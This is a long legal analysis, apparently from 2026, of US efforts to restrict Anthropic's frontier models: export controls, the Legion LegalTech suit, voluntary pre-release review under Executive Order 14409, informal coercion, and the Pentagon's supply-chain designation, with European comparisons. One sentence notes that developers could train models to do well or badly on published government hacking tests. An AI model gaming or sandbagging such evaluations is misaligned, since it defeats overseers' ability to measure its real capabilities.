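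Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had gone through that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that Commerce's is-informed letter had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments review. That comparison doesn't settle what section 4817 requires. Commerce's better argument is that "interim" controls are those imposed before the full process is over. But the sentence in section 4817 that provides for interim controls applies them only to technology the government has already identified.

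The second source was a regulation on military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or a military-intelligence use, connected with China, Russia, Venezuela, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia or a few countries under heavier embargo. A letter barring Chinese and Russian users would have fitted this rule, but Lutnick's letter also covered civilians from countries outside it, such as Canada and France.

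Commerce could defend the wider order by pointing to the word "diversion", since an account in Toronto may belong to a Russian officer and Anthropic had just said that it couldn't tell. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it reports no known precedent for using this rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Requiring Anthropic to verify its foreign customers would have addressed the risk of diversion without blocking legitimate users.

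### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both sources of authority apply only to exports and similar transfers of an item. When a customer in Paris gets an answer from a model, the model itself stays on a server, probably in the United States. A foreign national in Chicago can do the same without anything leaving the country.

Export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." For example, an American firm that shows a Chinese engineer in Texas the drawings for a controlled engine part has exported them to China, even if the drawings never leave Texas. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

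Model weights fit this rule well because, as Rozenshtein argues, a foreign employee who can copy them has received the technology itself. He adds that enforcing the rule against such employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Ordinary users, however, never receive the weights, so applying the order to them depends on treating access to a running model as a "release".

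Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that a stretch. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" isn't a release because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Fable's users see neither its weights nor its source code. BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

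Commerce would probably respond that giving access to a model is close to giving away the technology, because a user could send it a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a rival model with much of the same ability. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it.

BIS leaves object code out of its deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from it. Given that exclusion, it would be odd to treat one ordinary chat as a release just because millions of chats could help someone build a copy of the model. The distillation argument would better support a cap on the number of questions a foreign account may ask.

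Opponents of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress sometimes passes a law to settle a dispute about existing powers. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit refused to draw the same inference from a pending export bill.

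### Answers as controlled information

The government has a more promising argument that doesn't depend on releasing the model. The Act defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item, and some software for breaking into networks is controlled. If Fable writes instructions for building such software and sends them to someone in Moscow, the instructions have left the country, whether or not the weights have. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably brings some outputs within the regulations.

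The theory doesn't match Lutnick's letter very well, because he required a licence for the two models and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. It also covers only a tiny share of answers. For example, a Canadian who asks Fable to tidy up a spreadsheet receives nothing that export law controls. To justify cutting off all foreigners, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

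The evidence on that point conflicts. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and he named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such evaluations. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same office tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, so a judge would want to see the government's evaluation.

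Licensing answers because of the information in them would also raise a First Amendment problem. It would be an output limit and probably a prior restraint, much like the licence requirement that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s. Commerce would have a stronger First Amendment argument if it said it was controlling software with dangerous functions, but it would then face the earlier problem of showing that a user ever receives the software.

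### Published software and informational materials

The regulations exempt technology and software that is already public, so a textbook on encryption can be sent to any country without a licence. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly claim this exemption because anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The exemption for published material works best as a reply to Commerce's theory of release. If each conversation releases the model to the user, then a company that offers conversations to the whole public has arguably published the model. Commerce would answer that people can freely pass on published material, but nobody can pass on a model that sits on Anthropic's servers. That answer is persuasive, but it also undermines Commerce's claim that users received the model. The argument for exempting Mythos 5 is weaker under any theory, because only selected partners could use it.

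A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has the best claim to have published them and so to qualify for the exemption. Export law therefore does least to restrict releases that nobody can reverse. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open-weight models have so far escaped these controls. The Biden administration's rule on model weights, the only one BIS had written, excluded them, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

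Sanctions law protects information more explicitly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, and the Treasury has used it to stop Americans from supplying some cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment forbids the president to use IEEPA against "informational materials" such as books, films and photographs. In 2020 two federal trial judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

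A model's answer to a history question appears to be informational material, but the Treasury's rules protect only works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. The Berman Amendment contains no such condition, so a developer could argue that the Treasury has narrowed it unlawfully. The dispute may not matter for the June order, because Lutnick relied on export control law, which has no equivalent provision.

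### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act allow. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

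The government would probably have contested Legion's standing, or its right to sue. A plaintiff must show that it suffered a real injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would help. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that losing the model did "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Losing a tool at the centre of a company's product is a concrete injury, even if "existential" exaggerates it.

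Causation was less simple because Lutnick had written to Anthropic, not to Legion. The directive required Anthropic to cut off the Canadian programmers, but their American colleagues lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from the users the directive covered. Still, plaintiffs may sue over the predictable effects of regulating someone else. In 2025 the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules for cars, since carmakers who obeyed the rules would build cars that burn less fuel. A ruling against the directive would probably have helped Legion, because Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to restore access as soon as possible.

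No court tested these arguments, because Legion dropped its claims within a week of the order's end, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Lifting the order didn't automatically end the case, since a defendant that stops doing something after a lawsuit begins must show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had made a similar point when he sued. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company," he asked, in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. But with Fable 5 back online, Legion had little reason to keep paying for the lawsuit.

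### Review without the Administrative Procedure Act

Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including the sections on public comment and judicial review. If the case had continued, Legion would therefore have faced an obstacle that most opponents of federal agencies don't.

The leading decision on what review remains is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). In 2020, Commerce barred Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, from receiving American exports, saying that it used forced labour. Changji denied this and sued, arguing that the Act lets Commerce blacklist companies over weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not over human rights. Judge Katsas wrote for a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit that the APA claim was barred and that the company could ask only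 for *ultra vires* review, which covers official acts plainly beyond the agency's powers.

To win under that standard, a challenger must show that the agency violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in reading the law isn't enough. The court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football. It was even more deferential because the case involved foreign policy.

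Changji lost because the Act also lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry it out, unless some law prohibits the action. Commerce could use the same clause to defend the June letter. One of the Act's stated purposes is to prevent disruption of critical infrastructure, which hacking tools can cause.

The court also doubted that this kind of review covers an agency's violations of its own regulations. If it doesn't, a challenge to the June order would be much weaker, because many of the best objections are based on regulations.

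| Objection to the June order | Source of the rule | Prospects under *Changji* |
|---|---|---|
| The government hadn't identified the models as an emerging technology through the required process | The Act | Fair, though "interim" gives Commerce an answer |
| Access to a hosted model isn't an export or release | The Act uses the terms, but BIS's rules and opinions supply most of the detail | Uncertain |
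| Most foreign users have no link to the military-intelligence services covered | Regulations | Poor |
| Anthropic had already published the software | Regulations | Poor |
| The order restricted speech | The Constitution | Better, because the *Changji* standard doesn't govern constitutional claims |

A developer or customer would therefore do best to argue the First Amendment first. The Act doesn't mention constitutional claims, so it probably doesn't bar them. Users could rely on their right to receive information without proving what "release" means.

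*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) may help challengers less than its reputation suggests. The Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and told judges to decide the meaning for themselves. But it based that ruling on the APA's judicial-review section, which doesn't apply to export control. *Changji* had already held that export cases call for even more deference than the old practice did. *Loper Bright* might still influence judges, but Commerce could fairly argue that it doesn't change how much deference they owe in export cases.

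Agencies subject to the APA would have a harder time. If the Federal Trade Commission ordered a model offline as an unfair product, a court would interpret the commission's statute without deferring to the commission's reading, then examine its reasons for the order. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had dropped automatic seat belts without considering a rule that required airbags alone. The commission would likewise have to explain why a better filter wouldn't be enough and why it had left other models with the same abilities on sale.

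The agency's stated reason would also have to be its real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated purpose, enforcing voting rights, was contrived. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived, and the Defense Secretary celebrated the order. Under the APA, those facts could have helped a plaintiff demand the government's internal records.

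### Major questions, tariffs and delegation

Another argument against agencies' power to block a model is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for major agency decisions. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing the whole electricity industry away from coal.

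The June order has some of the same features. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people used the recalled model, and BIS had told companies for years that remote access wasn't an export. But Congress passed section 4817 to control new technologies that it couldn't list in advance, and Lutnick's letter applied to two models from one company for 18 days. A challenge would be stronger if Commerce sent such letters to every frontier developer before each launch, because it would then be running the approval system that Mark and Scher concluded it has no power to create.

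The Court's most recent major ruling on presidential economic powers, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), concerned the tariffs Trump imposed under IEEPA. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the Court held 6–3 that this doesn't include taxing them. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other conservatives relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

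Opponents of the June order can cite the tariff ruling to show that claiming an emergency doesn't broaden the meaning of a statute's words, but the ruling is of limited help to them. Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the June order didn't tax anyone. Forbidding exports, by contrast, is the main thing export control law does. IEEPA also has no clause like section 4821, so the importers didn't need to show the extreme kind of error that *Changji* requires. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, repeated his view that the major questions doctrine doesn't belong in foreign affairs. Only three justices used the doctrine against the tariffs, so it is unclear whether a majority would apply it to an export order.

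A challenger could also claim that Congress gave away too much of its lawmaking power, but this nondelegation argument would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court has accepted it only in 1935, and rejected it again, 6–3, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Congress need only state a general policy and set boundaries that a court can recognise. The Export Control Reform Act lists its purposes in some detail, and the Court has allowed broader delegations in foreign affairs since 1936, when it upheld a law letting the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay.

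The Commerce Department could reduce its legal risk by writing a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps for items it hasn't yet classified. BIS used it in 2020 for AI software that finds objects in satellite images. A published rule could specify which hacking abilities it covers and apply to every developer whose models have them, though Commerce would still need to explain convincingly how a hosted model leaves the country.

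Even a perfect rule of this kind couldn't keep a model from Americans. The June order cut them off only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that checks passports could obey a similar order and still serve every citizen and permanent resident in the country, including any who wanted to use the model for an attack.

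## Voluntary review, informal pressure and retaliation

Officials who can't block a model under existing law can still ask its developer to wait. The developer may agree because it shares their concern, or because it fears what they will do if it refuses. The First Amendment lets the government persuade a company to hold back speech but not threaten the company into doing so, and it is often hard to prove which happened.

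### What Executive Order 14409 says

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Because the process measures only hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a biological virus but couldn't break into a network would fall below the threshold.

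The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The order sets no interval between release to the partners and release to everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

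Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause restricts only what agencies may do under that section, and another clause preserves their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. It did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing its export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed it.

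### A framework that few people have read

A White House official said the framework was finished by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen its details on 4 August, the day officials were due to brief them. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

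It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before release.

Semafor expected the framework to resemble tests already under way. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that five developers had agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by the spring. Those tests had no formal consequences, but officials could use the results to decide whether to press a developer to hold back a model.

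### Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the September accord

In April, before the order existed, officials objected to Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos. Press accounts described a disagreement, but thezvi writes that the White House "said no" and that Anthropic complied. European officials had been pressing the company to include important European firms. Meanwhile, federal agencies were arranging to use Mythos themselves. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with customers that officials had approved. In both cases the government influenced which companies could use a model, although no statute gave it the authority to choose them.

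On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. The accord does not appoint a government auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

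The accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no new legal duties, but it could still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could argue the same about a company that told customers it had outside audits and then didn't commission any. A large developer that copied the promises into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 would also have to keep them.

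### When persuasion becomes coercion

The leading case on informal pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission couldn't ban or seize anything, so it sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered objectionable, including the novel *Peyton Place*. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and told them that it could recommend prosecutions and had sent its lists to the police. One wholesaler received at least 35 of these notices. After each one, a police officer usually visited to ask what the wholesaler had done about it, and the wholesaler returned its unsold copies to the publishers.

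The Supreme Court ruled against the commission, 8–1. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which distributors were free to ignore. The Court replied that people don't lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and it treated the notices as a prior restraint without any of the usual safeguards. It allowed officials to consult privately with a distributor when they were genuinely helping it comply with the law. That exception is hard to apply to frontier models, because no federal law specifies which models a developer may release.

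*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent letters urging the companies she regulated to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The Court unanimously held that the NRA had a plausible claim. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten to use their powers in order to suppress its speech.

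To distinguish the two, the Court considered four factors that lower courts had developed: the official's tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor decides a case. The table applies all four factors to the three federal efforts about which the most is known.

| Factor | Mythos request, April | Executive Order 14409, June | Accord, September |
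|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Disagreement in one account, refusal in another | Invitation, with a denial of any licensing duty | Joint public promise |
| Power over the developer | No approval law, but the Pentagon was already excluding Anthropic as a supplier | Several agencies with powers under other laws | The same agencies |
| Perceived threat | Anthropic complied, for reasons that may have included agreement | More plausible after the export controls ten days later | No public sign of one |
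| Stated consequences | None reported | None in the order, unknown for the framework | Possible legislation later |

None of these is as strong a case as *Vullo*, in which the regulator allegedly offered a specific deal. The Mythos request comes closest, because Anthropic had just seen how the administration treats a company that refuses. Courts read requests in context, so each time the government uses a formal power against one developer, its later requests to any developer sound more like threats, even when they are polite.

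A challenger would also have to show that officials were suppressing speech. Officials trying to keep Mythos's hacking tools from spreading could argue that they were concerned with what the software does, not with speech. The accord would probably survive a challenge even if the companies had signed it under pressure, since it calls for them to monitor and audit their models and doesn't dictate the models' outputs.

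### Why a company that complies may never sue

If an official phones a developer and asks it to delay releasing a model for two weeks, the developer has no written order to show a judge, and the two weeks will probably end before any court can rule. Once the model is out, the developer can get an injunction only by showing that officials are likely to do it again.

A lawsuit for damages would face other obstacles. The NRA won at the Supreme Court, but in 2025 an appeals court ended its damages claim because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable. Damages are even harder to win from federal officials, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people can't sue them for damages over First Amendment retaliation unless Congress authorizes it.

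The developer also has to keep dealing with the same officials, which may discourage it from suing. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued, but the distributor didn't. The Court explained that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, so censorship might go unchallenged if publishers couldn't sue. If an AI developer doesn't sue, its customers are the most likely to sue in its place, but they may never learn that officials influenced who got access.

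*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes such suits harder. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court rejected their request for an injunction, 6–3, because they couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or would probably cause more. The Court didn't decide whether officials had coerced anyone. An American company on Anthropic's list of 70 could trace its loss to the government more easily, since Anthropic had planned to give it access before officials objected, but it would still have to show a continuing or future injury. European firms on the list would have a more basic problem, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

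### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, over a punishment that the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It didn't sue over the Mythos request or the June export controls.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that barred uses including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without human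 control and that existing law hadn't anticipated surveillance by AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A few days later the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under one of the statutes.

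Hegseth's ultimatum, which set a deadline and an explicit consequence, satisfies all four *Vullo* factors. But he was demanding a contract term, and refusing one isn't obviously speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) raised this doubt within weeks of the lawsuits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a retaliation claim.

### Retaliation and restriction

A court judges a restriction on speech by the government's aim and how well the rule fits that aim. In a retaliation case, the government may have done something it was otherwise free to do, such as ending a contract, but for a forbidden reason. The plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that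 it would have acted the same way without the speech. ABC made a retaliation claim against the FCC's early licence review.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation. Amodei's public arguments about military AI were protected speech, and the government didn't dispute that its measures would deter others. As for motive, Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" in his announcement, and the Pentagon had written in its four-page justification that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

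The government argued that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. The district court found several facts hard to reconcile with that argument. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the same technology he later called a danger. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the justification emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to the memo, Anthropic might disable Claude during combat, but the company had no way to access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

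Lin also found that the main designation exceeded its statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, 2–1. That designation rests on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, even if its motives are good. The Pentagon will also need newer models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's remark that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". This partly answers Lin's point about installed models, since Anthropic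 could build new refusals into the next version.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Lin had treated the continued negotiations as evidence that officials wanted to punish the company publicly while making a deal in private.

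The rulings differ partly in scope. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings, which are much harder to explain as a dispute over one contract. Even so, the D.C. Circuit's finding of no causal link is difficult to reconcile with a justification that cites Anthropic's conduct in the press. The court would have been more convincing if it had found only that refusing the term would have led to exclusion whether or not Amodei had spoken. Lin had some evidence against that too, because the government told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract said.

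Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and thought it covered only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under a broader reading, the government could label any contractor a security risk for openly enforcing a restriction that officials dislike. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

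On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

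### What the government may demand when it buys

The government is free to decide what it buys, so the Pentagon may insist that its version of a model analyse foreign intelligence or carry out cyberattacks, and it may buy from another company if the developer refuses. This is true even if the developer regards its training choices as expression.

The government has less freedom to punish a supplier for speaking outside the contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish collector said he lost his county contract for criticising county officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from such punishment, but that judges must weigh their speech against the government's interests as a customer. Lin thought this test, which is more forgiving to the government, didn't apply to Anthropic because the government had gone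 far beyond managing its own contracts. She added that Anthropic would win under it anyway.

A shipbuilder's use of Claude shows where the limits probably lie. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of the ship's weapons systems, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can also forbid the shipbuilder to use Claude on the Pentagon's contract. It is less clear whether that prohibition covers an accounting program that supports the contract only indirectly, and National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. Lin set aside the broader ban in Hegseth's announcement, which would also have stopped the shipbuilder from using Claude to design a yacht for a private customer.

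In a brief supporting Anthropic, TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, argues that conditions in a government contract are unconstitutional if they reach beyond that contract. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to the health charities' funding in 2013. The principle would also limit an agency that offered to buy a model only if the developer delayed releasing it to everyone else. The agency could pay for early access, but it would have trouble justifying a condition on what the developer publishes to others.

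### The case for voluntary review

Voluntary review can begin quickly. The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework, while Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make review mandatory. The NSA also has reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the government worries about. The agency knows things about foreign hackers that developers don't, so it may recognise a danger that a developer's staff would miss.

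The Congressional Research Service says that early access could reveal vulnerabilities sooner, but that a voluntary system fails if important developers decline to take part. Collecting sensitive details about models in government systems also creates a target for spies. thezvi thinks formal review of the most powerful models may be necessary, and notes that CAISI's tests haven't noticeably slowed releases.

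Critics object that companies may have to obey rules they can't read. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary arrangements tend to become expected practice, and that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets a classified threshold. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, so a well-connected security company could get a powerful model months before its competitors. Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, argues that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders.

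Chilson's comparison is persuasive on procedure. A licensing law has to give officials a standard and a deadline, and a developer that is denied a license can go to court. An informal request can cause the same delay without any of these protections. But the reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the tests and their results. The White House could publish how long a review lasts, who chooses the partners, and whether a developer that declines will face any consequence, without revealing the test questions.

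## European and Chinese law on approval before publication

In the United States, a law requiring approval before a model's release would face a presumption against prior restraints. The European Convention on Human Rights contains no such presumption and expressly lets governments license some media. The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the European Union (EU). China reviews chatbots, including their answers on political subjects, before they open to the public.

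### Article 10 and its three-part test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". A European who lost access to a chatbot could cite this text for a right to receive information, which American users have to derive from older cases such as *Lamont*. The European Court of Human Rights also applies the article to companies and to the equipment people use to send and receive information. Whether it covers answers that no human wrote is unsettled.

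A government may restrict this freedom if it passes a three-part test, which the court restated in *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022). First, the law must authorise the restriction in terms clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions. Malta failed this part of the test after its censors banned the play *Stitching*, because the law didn't make clear how much discretion the censors had. Second, the restriction must pursue an aim that Article 10 recognises, such as national security, public safety or preventing crime. Third, it must be "necessary in a democratic society", which requires the government to show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the restriction proportionate to its aim.

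The Strasbourg court applies the same three-step test to every restriction, rather than choosing between levels of scrutiny, but it varies how closely it checks the government's reasoning. It gives national authorities some room for their own judgement, called a margin of appreciation, which is narrow for political speech and wider where European countries have good reasons to differ. This makes results harder to predict, but a rule's focus on a particular topic doesn't by itself make the government almost certain to lose.

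### Licences for broadcasters

Article 10 also allows states to require "the licensing of broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises", but the European Court of Human Rights held in *Groppera Radio AG and Others v. Switzerland* that licensing decisions must still pass the rest of the Article 10 test. Governments therefore can't attach any condition they like to a licence. In that case, Switzerland had stopped a cable cooperative from relaying the programmes of a station that broadcast to Swiss listeners from a mountain in Italy. The judges called the licensing clause an exception of "limited scope", meant mainly for the technical side of broadcasting. They found that Switzerland had met the Article 10 test and ruled in its favour by 16 votes to three.

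The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Austria in *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* (1993). Residents of a housing development in Linz wanted a cable channel to discuss their common affairs. The authorities refused because only the national broadcaster could run a station. The court accepted that a monopoly might improve the quality and balance of programmes, but held unanimously that it was disproportionate, since other countries protected balance by attaching conditions to private stations' licences. Technical progress also meant that a shortage of frequencies could no longer justify the monopoly, as Austria's government accepted. In the United States, the scarcity argument from *Red Lion* is still good law.

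In *NIT*, the Strasbourg court allowed Moldova to revoke a television station's licence because of what it broadcast. NIT was one of five channels with national coverage, and its news strongly favoured the Communist opposition. Moldovan law required news bulletins to treat political parties in a balanced way. Between 2009 and 2011 the regulator penalised NIT 11 times for breaking that rule, with warnings, fines, advertising bans and a five-day suspension. In 2012 it monitored the main news bulletins of all five channels for five days, found that NIT was still biased and revoked its licence.

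The court upheld the revocation. It gave Moldova wide discretion in choosing how to ensure that viewers heard different opinions, partly because there were still few national frequencies in 2012. It also relied on the gradual increase in penalties, the station's access to the courts, its freedom to keep broadcasting online, and its right to apply for a new licence after a year.

NIT had complained that prominent politicians wanted it shut down. The European Court of Human Rights found their statements insufficient to show that the regulator had acted on their wishes, especially since six of the regulator's nine members had taken office before the government changed. Judge AliKhan gave the president's demands more weight in the ABC case, but she also had the FCC chairman's own remarks as evidence. A dissent in the NIT case called the revocation of the channel's licence a form of prior restraint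 and criticised the majority for paying too little attention to how digital media had changed broadcasting.

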